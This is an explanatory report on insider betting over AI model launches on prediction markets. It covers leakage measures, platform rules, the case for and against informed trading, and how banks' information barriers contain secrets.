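Deadline contracts cause a further problem because their price should fall each day that nothing happens. Suppose a contract on a launch within 30 days opens at 50 cents, and traders think a launch is equally likely on any day. After 15 days without one, the chance of a launch in the remaining 15 is only about 29%, so the price should have fallen to 29 cents. If an insider then pushes the price back up to 50 cents the night before the launch, the leakage score is zero. Nechepurenko corrects for this by subtracting the expected price instead of the opening price in the numerator. The corrected score here would be about 0.4.

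Even with the correction, the method fails in most cases. Nechepurenko could score only 88 of 12,708 markets on subjects where insiders seemed likely. Many of the others couldn't be scored because their wording didn't point to one clear event with a known time. Only 12 of the 88 scores stayed roughly the same when he measured from slightly different times. He also tried the 32 contracts from well-known suspected insider cases, but only one qualified. That contract, on the approval of Bitcoin funds, scored 0.012, which means almost no leakage.

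### Deadline contracts and OpenAI's launches

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* also states that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve deadline contracts. This figure is based on only eight episodes, which together cover the same 32 contracts. It could be seven of the eight episodes or 28 of the 32 contracts, but only about two-thirds of the contracts name a deadline in their question. The others include contracts on Google's search rankings and on who would win the 2024 US presidential election.

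Even the lower share doesn't show that insiders prefer deadline contracts, because Polymarket lists so many of them. For example, it offered 63 different deadlines for a US strike on Iran. To test for a preference, one would need to know how common deadline contracts are among similar markets where nobody suspects insider trading.

There is still good reason to expect insiders to use deadline contracts, because these reward people who know when something will happen. Outsiders may be confident that a model is coming but have little idea which week it will be released.

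Inside knowledge is worth more when the contract is more precise. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025.

| Period the contract covered | Average price of "Yes" | Profit on a winning $1,000 bet at that price |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 cents | $9,000 |
| More than a day, up to a week | 25 cents | $3,000 |
| More than a week | 43 cents | $1,325 |

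An employee who knows the exact launch day would therefore profit most by buying a contract that pays out if the launch happens that day, provided enough people are willing to sell.

None of these studies gives separate results for OpenAI's launches. Mitts and Ofir mention a trader who appeared to know about the browser launch in advance. *ForesightFlow* lists the same launch and the release date of Google's Gemini 3.0 as suspected cases but does not calculate a score for either. The count by Unusual Whales is therefore the most specific figure for OpenAI.

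### How common is it in shares and options?

Researchers have studied insider trading in shares for much longer than insider betting, but they still have to estimate how much goes undetected. In *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?*, Patel and Putniņš started with cases that US authorities had prosecuted. The number of prosecutions depends on both how often people trade illegally and how often the authorities catch them, so Patel and Putniņš modelled the two together. They estimated that insider trading occurs before about one in five takeovers and one in twenty quarterly earnings announcements.

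Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam looked for unusual trading in options on the targets of 1,859 US takeovers from 1996 to 2012. They found abnormally high volume before about a quarter of the takeovers. The SEC had brought cases over fewer than a tenth. Some of the unusual trading probably followed rumours or good guesses, but they concluded that these were unlikely to explain more than half of it.

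These rates can't be applied directly to model launches, although launches resemble takeovers in that many people know beforehand and the news arrives on one day. The stock studies estimate how many *events* attract insider trading, while the Polymarket studies count suspicious wallets or bets. The AI figure comparable to the stock studies' would be the share of launches on which at least one insider bet, and nobody has estimated it. That share could be high even if insiders were a tiny fraction of traders, since one insider per launch would be enough.

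Insider betting is probably a small part of Polymarket by value. The $143 million that Mitts and Ofir found is about 0.3% of the $54.4 billion that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective says people had wagered there by March 2026.

### What the exchanges do and what they miss

Exchanges can have information that researchers lack. Kalshi knows who its customers are and, as an exchange supervised by the CFTC, must monitor trading. It can punish a customer itself and also refer the case to the CFTC, as it did with the MrBeast editor. Only the authorities can bring criminal charges, so a referral matters most when the sums are large.

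Polymarket's international exchange can also refer suspicious bets to the authorities, as it says it did with the soldier's. But it knows much less about its customers than Kalshi does, and they can evade a ban more easily by opening another wallet. Mitts and Ofir point out that this gives insiders a reason to choose Polymarket over Kalshi.

Tracing a wallet's funds is sometimes a better way to identify its owner than studying its bets. In its August study, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective followed funds into and out of wallets that had bet on Iran. If the money came from a cryptocurrency exchange that checks identities, that exchange may know the owner's name, and investigators with legal powers can ask for it.

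An exchange can also ask customers where they work. The question may deter some people and makes it harder to plead ignorance later, but a dishonest insider can lie, and an employee's friend can answer truthfully and still be trading on a tip. No exchange has a list of all the employees, contractors and partners who know OpenAI's next release date. Each exchange also sees only its own trades, so someone who spreads bets across Kalshi, Polymarket and the stock market may look ordinary on each.

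Some traders seem to disguise their success. ForkLog reports on nine Polymarket accounts that made more than $2.4 million, almost all from bets on US military operations. They won 98% of their bets and placed some small losing ones, apparently to look less suspicious. The analyst who described them said there was no evidence that the owners were in the military, or even American.

### What a lab can learn from contracts about itself

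The most useful thing for a lab to watch is probably the prices of contracts on the same launch with different deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses such prices to separate traders' views on whether an event will happen from their views on when. A week before the strike on Iran, a contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents and one on a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives 27%, the implied chance that a strike would come by 28 February if it came by 31 December.

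Suppose a contract on "released by 13 December" costs 20 cents and one on "released by 31 December" costs 80 cents. The same calculation gives 25%. If the first contract jumps to 60 cents while the second rises only to 82, the figure becomes 73%. Traders have hardly changed their minds about whether the model is coming this month, but they now expect it much sooner. If the lab does plan to release it by 13 December, and staff can find no public clue that would explain the jump, the date may have leaked.

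The jump wouldn't show who leaked the information. It might have started with an employee, a supplier or a reporter, or with an outsider who guessed well. A big move also doesn't mean that an insider bet a lot of money. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that some trading bots search for signs of insiders and alert people so they can bet the same way, so a modest bet can set off much more buying.

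Labs also shouldn't assume that a leak would always show up in market prices. Fan and colleagues examined 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen. One day before the first public report, prices pointed to the right outcome only 56% of the time. Only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, and once the current price was known, no group of accounts helped predict whether an event would happen within days. AI launches may differ from geopolitical events.

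Unlike the researchers in this section, a lab knows its planned launch date beforehand. It can list the new accounts that make large bets on the launch before the outcome is known, including those that bet on the wrong week. If 13 new accounts back the right week and 12 back other weeks, guesswork is a reasonable explanation. If all 25 back the right week and there was no public clue, the lab has good grounds to check its own records of who knew the date.

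## Is there a good case for letting insiders bet?

The case for letting lab staff bet on their employer's secrets is weak, although there is a good case for letting well-informed people bet. Insiders' bets can make prices more accurate, so the public may learn sooner that a model is coming or that something has gone wrong. But even the main defenders of informed trading accept that an employer may forbid it, and a lab has better ways to share what its staff know.

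### The argument for insiders

In a 1966 book, the legal scholar Henry Manne defended insider trading in shares. Suppose a share costs $50, and news due next week will make it worth $60. If insiders buy today and push the price to $56, the price is closer to the share's real value a week early, and anyone who then has to sell gets $6 more. Manne also thought that trading profits could reward employees for valuable ideas. But insiders can also profit from bad news, so an engineer who ruined a launch could earn as much as one who saved it.

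Manne's later essay, *Insider Trading: Hayek, Virtual Markets, and the Dog that did not Bark* (2006), adds that insider trading was common before regulators acted against it. Manne doubted that directors and large shareholders would have kept quiet if it had been hurting them. Uneasy Money's *Henry Manne and the Dubious Case for Insider Trading* (2018) replies that a similar observation "might be made about slavery and polygamy".

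The argument is stronger for prediction markets than for stock markets. Macey and Enriques (2026) point out in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* that stock markets direct savings to companies, whereas a prediction market produces little except its prices. A trader who knows the answer makes those prices more accurate. The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued for prediction markets for nearly 40 years, said of insiders, "You want them trading," in an interview with Roytburg (2026) for *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*.

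Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, found that speculative markets had been at least as accurate as the competing forecasts in every known field comparison. For example, orange juice futures improved on official weather forecasts, and election markets beat opinion polls. But insiders account for little of this accuracy, since nobody has inside information about things like the weather.

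Accurate prediction-market prices on AI releases would be useful to some people. For example, a start-up about to pay for a year's use of one model would like to know that a cheaper one is coming out within days.

### What the platforms say

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to sound like Hanson. In the November 2025 interview in which he welcomed traders with an information advantage, he also called such trading inevitable but said the line between fair and unfair trading had to be clear, according to Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal*. CBS News' *Polymarket CEO says his prediction market is "the most accurate thing* reports his argument that a contract on Venezuela gives people a reason to research the country. That part of his case applies to outsiders, not to an engineer who only has to read the launch calendar at work.

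In January 2026, Kalshi cofounder Tarek Mansour endorsed the Torres bill on government officials. Kalshi's rulebook already banned insider trading. Coplan held that Polymarket could police itself, according to *An anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 betting on Maduro's downfall* (Schwartz, 2026).

On 23 March, Polymarket changed the rules on both its exchanges to forbid bets based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and bets by people who can influence the outcome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the ban can apply even to someone who heard the secret second-hand. By late April, the platforms had also barred employees from trading contracts tied to their employers, as Roytburg reports. An OpenAI engineer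 who bets on OpenAI's next release therefore risks losing their account, whatever the courts decide about swaps.

Polymarket's public statements have been less consistent than its rules. After Gannon Van Dyke's arrest, its chief legal officer said the case proved that insiders were easy to find. Popular Information points out that the indictment describes press and social media reports drawing attention to the bets, but doesn't mention Polymarket's own systems. Berkman Klein Center's *Dozens of Polymarket Bets Show Signs of Insider Trading, The Times Finds* (2026) quotes Coplan calling the Maduro bet "more of a fluke". Webull's *Polymarket Founder Says Insider Trading Fears Are 'Outlandish And Baseless'* reports that he also told a Harvard audience that fears of game-fixing and insider trading were "outlandish and baseless".

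By August, however, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own customers to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). In October, Mansour argued that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*).

Polymarket's change of position is weak evidence about whether Hanson is right, because both companies need to satisfy regulators and to attract customers who believe they have a chance of winning. About a week after Polymarket's new rules came out, the CFTC's enforcement director promised to prosecute insider trading on prediction markets (Roberts, 2026, *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*).

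### Who pays for the accuracy?

A market maker is a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell, hoping to earn the gap between the two prices. Market makers lose money to insiders and can't tell who the insiders are, so they charge everybody more.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a lab releases a model this month, and outsiders put the chance at 50%. Of every 100 customers, 10 work at the lab and know whether the release is coming. The other 90 are guessing, so 45 of them buy and 45 sell. If the release is coming, the 10 insiders also buy, which makes 55 buyers and 45 sellers. If it isn't, they sell, which makes 45 buyers and 55 sellers.

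When a customer asks to buy, the chance that the model is coming is therefore 55 ÷ (55 + 45), or 55%. A market maker who sells for less than 55 cents will lose money on average. By the same reasoning, so will one who pays more than 45 cents to buy.

| Insiders among 100 customers | Customers buy at | Customers sell at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 cents |
| 10 | 55 cents | 45 cents | 10 cents |
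| 30 | 65 cents | 35 cents | 30 cents |

With 10 insiders, each of the 90 guessers loses 5 cents a share on average, or $4.50 in total. The insiders make 45 cents each, also $4.50 in total, and the market maker breaks even. If half of the guessers leave because they keep losing, 10 of the remaining 55 customers are insiders and the gap grows to 18 cents, which may drive out more of them.

The public does get a better forecast in return. The market maker raises the estimate after each purchase and lowers it after each sale. If the model is coming, purchases should outnumber sales by about 10 in the first 100 orders, which raises the estimate from 50% to about 88%. Without insiders, the estimate would stay near 50%.

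Macey and Enriques accept that insiders widen the gap, but think this matters much less in prediction markets than in share markets, where a wider gap makes it more expensive for companies to raise money. A bettor who gives up loses only some entertainment. Hanson, more bluntly, tells his students that if they can't see the fool at a poker table, they are the fool and should leave.

This answer leaves out a point that Macey and Enriques themselves emphasise. Ordinary bettors' losses also pay the skilled outsiders who make most prices accurate. If insiders take that money, or the bettors leave, outsiders have less reason to do their research.

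### Would a lab ever say yes?

Macey and Enriques want little or no regulation of informed trading as such. They would let a meteorologist with a better model bet on the weather. But they treat the Google engineer's alleged conduct as ordinary misuse of an employer's property, because Google produced the rankings and kept them confidential. Hanson also accepts that organisations may use contracts to keep their secrets. In 2007 he argued that each company should decide for itself whether insiders may trade its shares.

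A lab would have little reason to allow bets on its launches, because its rivals can read the price. If a lab wants the public to know a release date, it can announce the date.

Hanson compares betting with journalism. Society tolerates people who leak secrets to reporters, so he thinks any law that stops officials from betting should, to be consistent, also stop them from talking to the press. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a source can explain what is wrong and a reporter can check it. A bet shows only which way the bettor expects the price to move, and bettors make more money if nobody else learns the information until they have finished betting.

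A bet can also give someone a reason to change the outcome. French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win weather bets, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*. An engineer who has bet against a launch could delay it by insisting on another round of tests.

Macey and Enriques compare such bets to life insurance. The law lets people insure a spouse's life, but not the life of a stranger whose death would only bring them money. Macey and Enriques want exchanges to refuse most contracts whose outcome a trader can influence. Many contracts on release dates would probably fail that test, since a few people at the lab choose the date.

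Hanson's 2007 paper suggests a compromise in which well-informed traders must announce their trades in advance, perhaps by an hour. This would protect the guessers in the example above, because a market maker who knew that a buyer worked at the lab would charge nearly a dollar. It would also take away most of the insider's profit and reveal the lab's secret even faster.

### Does accuracy depend on insiders?

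Most prices seem to become accurate without insiders. In a June 2026 draft that Macey and Enriques rely on, Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute Polymarket's accuracy to the roughly 3% of accounts that are persistently skilled. These accounts traded in an average of 78 markets each, far more than anyone could have inside information about. The researchers identify only 967 accounts as likely insiders, about half as many as their April screen flagged. Trades by these likely insiders made up about 0.2% of trading volume and occurred in 6% of markets.

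That count would miss careful insiders. An average over all markets is also a poor guide to markets on release dates, which staff know and outsiders have to guess. Staff bets would probably make prices in those markets much more accurate, but the public would only learn slightly earlier what the lab was about to announce anyway.

### Markets inside companies

A company can also let employees bet among themselves. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels, chemicals and building materials. (The version published in 2015 does not name Koch.) Employees did not have to risk their own money.

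| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main questions | Would the company meet its quarterly goals? | How many cars would it sell each week? Which new features would focus groups like? | What would happen to the economy, commodity prices and government policy? |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 chosen employees, of whom 57 took part |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |
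| Accuracy | Better than the forecasts implied by experts' estimates | Squared error 25% lower than the sales expert's | Better than the forecasts implied by experts' estimates |
| Main bias | Optimism | Optimism about new features | Little |

Squared error counts a miss of 20 cars as four times as bad as a miss of 10, so a 25% reduction in squared error means the typical miss is about 13% smaller. The result for Ford is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The comparisons at Google and Koch are less demanding tests, because their experts were helping to design the contracts and may not have tried as hard to forecast.

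The Google data include a rare direct test of insiders. People who worked on a project, and their friends, made 10% of the trades in markets about it. They tended to be too optimistic, and their trades were not systematically profitable. Experienced engineers at headquarters did better, so people outside the project teams had useful knowledge. Insiders' bets on outside exchanges may still be informative, because Google's project teams were predicting whether they would meet their own goals and may have wanted to look confident in front of management. Predicting a launch is much easier for someone who has seen the final date.

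Google's markets sometimes changed decisions. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees kept betting that it would fail again. Managers investigated, changed the plan and made the hire the next quarter.

The markets have two limits that matter to an AI lab. Google left out some projects because they were too secret for every employee to see a price. A lab would probably have to leave out its unreleased models for the same reason, or restrict those markets to people who already know the plans. Companies have also struggled to keep such markets going. According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), Hanson said that the companies in the study discontinued theirs. But *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google had started a new one by the end of 2021.

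### Forecasting without money

On public forecasting sites such as Metaculus, people publish probabilities and compete on accuracy instead of profit. One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a launch an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

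Koch's experience suggests people will forecast carefully for recognition alone. Its traders received no prizes, yet they averaged 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google. Hanson's 2007 paper warns that markets without money work only on subjects people enjoy, but AI releases are surely one of those.

Insiders who make unpaid forecasts don't profit from their inside information, but they can still reveal it. If a known OpenAI engineer publishes a 97% forecast for a launch this week, readers will infer that the engineer knows the launch is planned. Lab staff can forecast publicly on subjects where they have no inside information, such as elections.

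### Bets on AI safety incidents

The public has a much stronger interest in learning about dangers than about release dates. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a lab reports a serious safety incident by 30 June. If the price jumped from 5 cents to 40 cents, customers and regulators would know to ask the lab questions.

The best precedent is the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty booster rocket, fell about 12% that day, far more than those of the other main contractors. The official inquiry took months to conclude that the booster was to blame. Hanson counts this as a success for markets, though the researchers who studied it couldn't work out whose trades had driven Thiokol's shares down.

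Lab staff would often be the first to know of an incident, and a market would pay them to reveal bad news that their managers wanted to hide. But an engineer who buys 10,000 "Yes" shares at 5 cents spends $500 and receives $10,000 if the lab reports an incident, which weakens the incentive to prevent one. An engineer who holds "No" shares profits if the lab keeps an incident quiet until July.

The US government dropped a similar idea in 2003. The Policy Analysis Market, funded by the defence research agency DARPA, would have let people bet on events in the Middle East, including coups and assassinations. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned of moral hazard, since someone could bet on an attack and then help carry it out. The government cancelled the project within days of the press exposing it. Macey and Enriques would likewise keep contracts that reward people for causing serious harm off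 exchanges.

A price is also a poor warning. A regulator can't learn from it which model is dangerous or how to fix that model, and the price may move because somebody wants to damage a rival lab. Staff who know about a danger can do more good by reporting the details through a protected channel.

Outsiders could still bet on broader questions, such as how many serious incidents all the labs together will report next year. One employee would find it hard to change that total much. Lab staff who know of an unreported incident should stay out of these markets too.

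### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Nobody has measured how much bets by lab employees improve prices on AI releases, or how many ordinary bettors leave because of insiders. Exchanges could get some evidence by comparing the accuracy of AI release contracts, and the gap between their buying and selling prices, before and after the exchanges barred employees in spring 2026. They would need to check whether employees had stopped betting.

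Better data wouldn't settle how much the bettors' losses matter. Hanson gives them little weight because adults choose to bet, but someone who thinks the platforms attract people who don't understand the odds will take the losses more seriously.

Data also cannot show when the public's interest in knowing a lab's secrets should outweigh the lab's right to keep them. Waiting a few days for the announcement of a routine launch does the public little harm. The public has a far stronger claim to know about a dangerous model, but in that case people need an account of the danger, which a market price cannot provide.

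## How do financial firms contain inside information, and does it work?

Banks, brokers and fund managers use information barriers (called Chinese walls in older documents), which are rules, access limits and supervision meant to keep inside information from people who could trade on it or don't need it. Barriers create useful records of who knew a secret and when, but information still gets through them. German banks, for example, traded their borrowers' shares suspiciously well while they were supposed to be keeping lending secrets from their traders.

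A large bank needs barriers because some of its staff advise companies on secret deals while others trade those companies' shares. If the law treated the whole bank as knowing whatever one banker knew, the bank would have to stop trading a company's shares whenever that company asked it for advice.

### One merger, from first call to announcement

Suppose a large chip maker, Alder, secretly wants to buy a smaller one, Birch. Birch's shares trade at $40, and Alder plans to offer $52. Alder hires a bank, which puts 15 people on the deal. They sit apart from the bank's traders, keep their files where nobody else can open them, and refer to the deal by a code name.

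The lead banker reports the deal to the control room, a small compliance team that keeps track of the bank's secret deals. The control room puts both companies on the watch list, which is confidential. Compliance staff monitor trading in the companies on this list without announcing a ban. The bank's traders don't know about the deal, so they keep buying and selling Birch shares for clients. If the bank ordered them to stop, they would know something was going on.

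A memo from the New York Stock Exchange and NASD (1991), then the self-regulatory body for US brokers, sets out the records a firm should keep. The control room should record when each company joined and left the watch list and name a banker who can explain why, but it doesn't have to write down the reason. The memo's main parts are still standard. The legal guide *Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2025) says an effective barrier needs, at a minimum, elements that include written policies, the two kinds of list and a procedure for bringing more people inside it.

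In the third week, the deal team wants to know how Birch's customers would react to a takeover. The bank's research analyst for chip makers would know, but asking could reveal the deal. So before asking, the team requests that the control room bring the analyst "over the wall". The control room records the analyst's name and department, the date, the companies involved and who made the request. From then on, compliance staff monitor the analyst as a temporary member of the deal team.

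People outside the bank go through a similar procedure. Alder wants to pay for Birch partly by selling new shares, so the bank must find out whether big investors would buy them. It calls a fund manager and asks, without naming the company, whether she will hear inside information and give up trading on it. If she agrees, the bank records her consent and tells her the plan. If she declines, the call ends and she can trade as before.

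Meanwhile, an employee in the bank's mortgage department buys 500 Birch shares for $20,000, when he usually spends about $2,000. His broker sends the bank copies of his trades, and the control room's software finds Birch on the watch list. According to NASD, a firm deciding whether to investigate should consider the timing of a trade and whether it was unusually large for that employee, and shouldn't ignore a trade merely because the employee works in a "non-sensitive" department. Compliance staff may start by checking whether he knows anyone on the deal team, since asking him about Birch could reveal the deal. Many banks require approval before a personal trade, which would have given them a chance to stop him earlier. If he had no inside information, he will make about $6,000 when Alder announces its offer.

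On the day of the announcement, the control room moves both companies to the restricted list, which the whole firm can see. Staff may not trade the shares of companies on this list, and usually the bank may not trade them for itself or recommend them to clients either. The merger is no longer a secret, but the deal team is still learning things the public doesn't know, such as whether a rival is preparing a higher bid.

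### What the law requires

Congress required US brokers to have barriers in 1988, after insider-trading scandals on Wall Street. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires them to "establish, maintain and enforce" written procedures reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. The other main rules cover fund managers, staff accounts and, in Europe, the companies the information is about.

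| Rule | Who must follow it | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Section 15(g), Securities Exchange Act (US) | Brokers and dealers | Written procedures that suit the firm's business, and evidence that staff follow them |
| Section 204A, Investment Advisers Act (US) | Fund managers and other investment advisers | Similar written procedures; a related SEC rule makes staff with access to clients' trades report their own every quarter |
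| Rules 3110 and 3210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), NASD's successor | US brokers and their staff | Reviews of the firm's and staff's trades, prompt investigation of suspicious ones, and the employer's consent for accounts at other brokers |
| Article 18, EU Market Abuse Regulation | Companies with traded securities, and the banks and lawyers acting for them | An insider list, which is a dated record of everyone who has been given a particular piece of inside information |
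| Article 11, EU Market Abuse Regulation | Companies and banks that sound out investors before a deal | Consent before disclosure, a warning not to trade, and records kept for at least five years |

The American rules leave the details to each firm. NASD's memo says a broker that does no investment banking, research or arbitrage usually needs neither a watch list nor a restricted list. Such a broker must still review employees' trades, investigate suspicious ones and train its staff.

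The EU's more specific rule requires insider lists to state why each person has the information and when they got it, and the company must give the list to the regulator on request. In the Birch deal, an investigator could compare the names on the list with those of people who bought shares before the announcement, but this would miss an insider's friend who traded on a tip.

Barriers also protect firms legally. Under the EU regulation, a bank can trade a company's shares while its lending department holds inside information about that company, if effective barriers keep the information from its traders. US law has a similar defence. Banks therefore have a good reason to build barriers that look convincing to regulators, but such barriers may not actually stop information from reaching traders.

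Under the U.S. Code, regulators normally inspect new brokers within six months of registration. For a 2012 report, SEC staff examined the information barriers at 19 brokerage firms. According to the law firm Proskauer, they were concerned about how much contact people with inside information had with other groups inside and outside the firm. JD Supra lists some of the practices they thought effective, such as monitoring which employees had opened confidential files and checking that only authorised people could enter sensitive areas. Some firms had also extended their trading reviews beyond shares to loans and several kinds of derivative.

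### Studies that find leaks

Because researchers can't listen in on conversations between bankers and traders, they look for trades or price changes that would be hard to explain unless someone had inside information.

Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider trading in credit derivatives*, studied credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a company failing to repay its debts. A bank that has lent to a company often hears of trouble early and can use these swaps to protect itself before the public finds out. Acharya and Johnson took the daily changes in swap prices for 79 North American companies from January 2001 to October 2004 and removed the part that each company's share price could explain. They then tested whether the remainder predicted the company's share price over the next five trading days.

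On average, unexplained rises in the price of credit protection did not come before falls in the share price. But for companies whose credit later worsened sharply, an unexplained 10% rise came before a fall of about 0.5%. The effect appeared only for bad news and was stronger for companies that borrowed from more banks, as one would expect if lenders were using what they knew.

Acharya and Johnson had only daily price quotes, so they couldn't see who was trading. Credit specialists may also have understood public warning signs sooner than shareholders did, although that wouldn't easily explain why the number of lending banks mattered. The swaps market didn't seem to be harmed. Insider trading usually widens the gap between buying and selling prices, but the gap was, if anything, narrower for companies with more lending banks.

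Fund managers and other institutions also lend to companies, and may learn secrets when a borrower renegotiates its loan. In *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that when institutions involved in such talks then traded the borrower's shares, those trades beat other managers' trades, and trades in other shares, by about 5.4% a year, or less than half a percent a month.

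An early draft of the study, Ivashina and Sun (2007), *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information*, used 110 loan renegotiations from 1998 to 2005 in which the interest rate changed and the public didn't find out the same day. It compared different managers' trades in the same shares, in case those shares did well for everyone, and each manager's trades in different shares, to account for general skill. The main weakness is that the researchers saw the managers' holdings only once a quarter, so they had to assume that the managers traded right after the talks. The draft put the advantage at 8.8% a year, considerably higher than the published estimate.

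The draft also notes that these institutions relied mostly on written procedures, whereas banks typically separated their departments physically as well. A lab that only adds a paragraph to its staff handbook would have a barrier more like these institutions' than the banks'.

### A study that finds little

In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) tested in several ways whether investment banks' clients profit from what the banks learn through work such as advising on takeovers, lending to companies or helping them sell shares. The data came from individual brokers and covered 1997 to 2002, according to a catalogue entry for the paper. More reassuringly, they found little evidence that clients traded on these connections. They concluded that institutions are reluctant to use inside information "in traceable manners".

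Broker-level data show trades much more precisely than quarterly holdings do, so the result is a reason to be cautious about Ivashina and Sun's estimate. But the result concerns banks' clients, and a bank could refuse to tip its clients and still let its own traders use the information.

### German banks and their borrowers

Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026), in *Know Your Customer*, tested that possibility with better data than the earlier studies had. They combined the German financial regulator's record of banks' trades with the central bank's register of large loans. They then examined about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as takeovers and profit warnings, between 2012 and 2017.

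The banks' trades before and after the news were both right 25.7% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected by chance. But when the news was a surprise that moved the shares by more than 2%, a bank with a lending relationship to the company was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get both trades right. These banks began building their positions up to four weeks before the news.

Haselmann and colleagues found that banks had a significant advantage in trading a borrower's shares only while the lending relationship lasted. If the advantage came from understanding the borrower well, it should also have appeared before the loan was made and after it was repaid. They also looked at news involving both a borrower and another company to which the bank had not lent, such as a joint venture. Before the joint news, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's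 shares in the right direction. It had no such advantage before that company's other news. The bank's expertise is unlikely to explain both results.

Haselmann and colleagues estimate that a bank made about €400,000 more per quarter from trading a borrower's shares than from trading other companies' shares. The average bank with such borrowers had 11 of them, which implies about €4.4 million in extra profit per quarter.

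Some of the trading looks deliberately discreet. Banks built their profitable positions in borrowers' shares through many small trades, and their advantage disappeared when the news moved the price by more than 10%. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions described in the German regulator's annual reports involved larger moves. This fits Griffin and colleagues' remark about traceable misuse, and suggests that their study could have missed carefully hidden trading.

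Inside information can also cross a barrier without anyone stating it. A bank's risk managers must see both its loans and its trades to work out how much the bank would lose if a borrower failed. Suppose they learn that a borrower is in trouble and cut the traders' limit on its shares from €50 million to €10 million. Even if the managers give no reason, the traders have to sell and can probably guess why. Haselmann and colleagues found that, before surprising news about a borrower, banks often closed positions that were about to lose money. They note that direct tips could have produced the same pattern.

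Inside information may also pass between banks. *Information Transmission between Banks and the Market for Corporate Control* (Bittner, Fecht and colleagues, 2023) found that banks with close ties to a takeover target's adviser bought more of the target's shares before the announcement. The advisers didn't appear to buy the shares themselves, so a check on an adviser's own trading would have found nothing.

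None of these studies compares similar firms with and without barriers, so they can't show how many leaks the barriers prevented. The German banks all operated under rules that called for barriers, and the 6.2-point figure might have been much larger without them.

*Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* (Tuch, 2014) proposes that regulators use statistical tests like these to detect misuse. Regulators would first have to combine their records. Before the German study, nobody had linked the two sets of records for supervision, because different authorities held them. The same problem arises with labs' records of their staff and prediction markets' records of bets.

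### Two firms that paid for weak barriers

The broker Virtu Americas executed orders for large investors and also traded for itself. In a lawsuit, the SEC (2023) alleged that practically anyone at the firm could open a database of those investors' completed trades with one of two widely shared usernames and passwords. This access would have let Virtu's own traders see that a big fund had been buying a stock all day and guess that it would buy more the next day. The SEC said the database was accessible in this way from January 2018 to early April 2019.

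Virtu Americas agreed to pay a $2.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). The SEC dropped its other claims, including the claim that Virtu had misled customers about its information barriers. The SEC could have continued to pursue those claims, because a court had already refused to dismiss them, according to National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025).

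The SEC's announcements describe a risk that traders would misuse the data but do not identify anyone who did. Under section 15(g), a firm can be liable for failing to safeguard inside information even if no one misuses it. The alleged flaw resembles the one in the Google case, where the company said every employee could use the tool that showed the secret search rankings. Google faces no similar liability under section 15(g), which covers only brokers and dealers.

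Morgan Stanley's failure cost much more. The bank bought large blocks of shares from investors and resold them. News that a big block is for sale tends to push the price down, so sellers had asked the bank to keep their plans secret. The SEC (2024) found that between June 2018 and August 2021, Pawan Passi, who ran the desk handling these sales, and a subordinate told selected investors about coming sales. Those investors sold the shares short and later used shares from the block to close their positions, which made buying the block less risky for Morgan Stanley.

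The SEC also found that the bank had failed to stop information about some sales from reaching a trading division on the other side of the barrier from Passi's desk. As a result, the bank couldn't properly check whether that division was trading on the information. Morgan Stanley agreed to give up about $138 million in profits and pay about $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. The total covered both the fraud and the weak barrier, so it doesn't show what the weak barrier alone would have cost. Passi paid $250,000, and the SEC barred him from working in the securities industry.

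Morgan Stanley had written rules on confidential information, but the head of the desk ignored them. Information barriers do little to stop leaks by people who are allowed to have the information.

### What a lab can copy

The leak studies cover firms whose business is trading or investing. AI labs worry mostly about personal trading by employees, contractors and their friends, which these studies don't measure. The studies are therefore a poor guide to how many lab employees would trade on a secret, though a better one to how secrets spread inside an organisation.

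The people who plan computing capacity at a lab are in much the same position as a bank's risk managers. If they cancel everyone's experiments for the second week of December to free up chips for a launch, hundreds of researchers can guess the launch date without being told. A lab that restricts access to its launch calendar also needs to consider what staff can infer from its other instructions.

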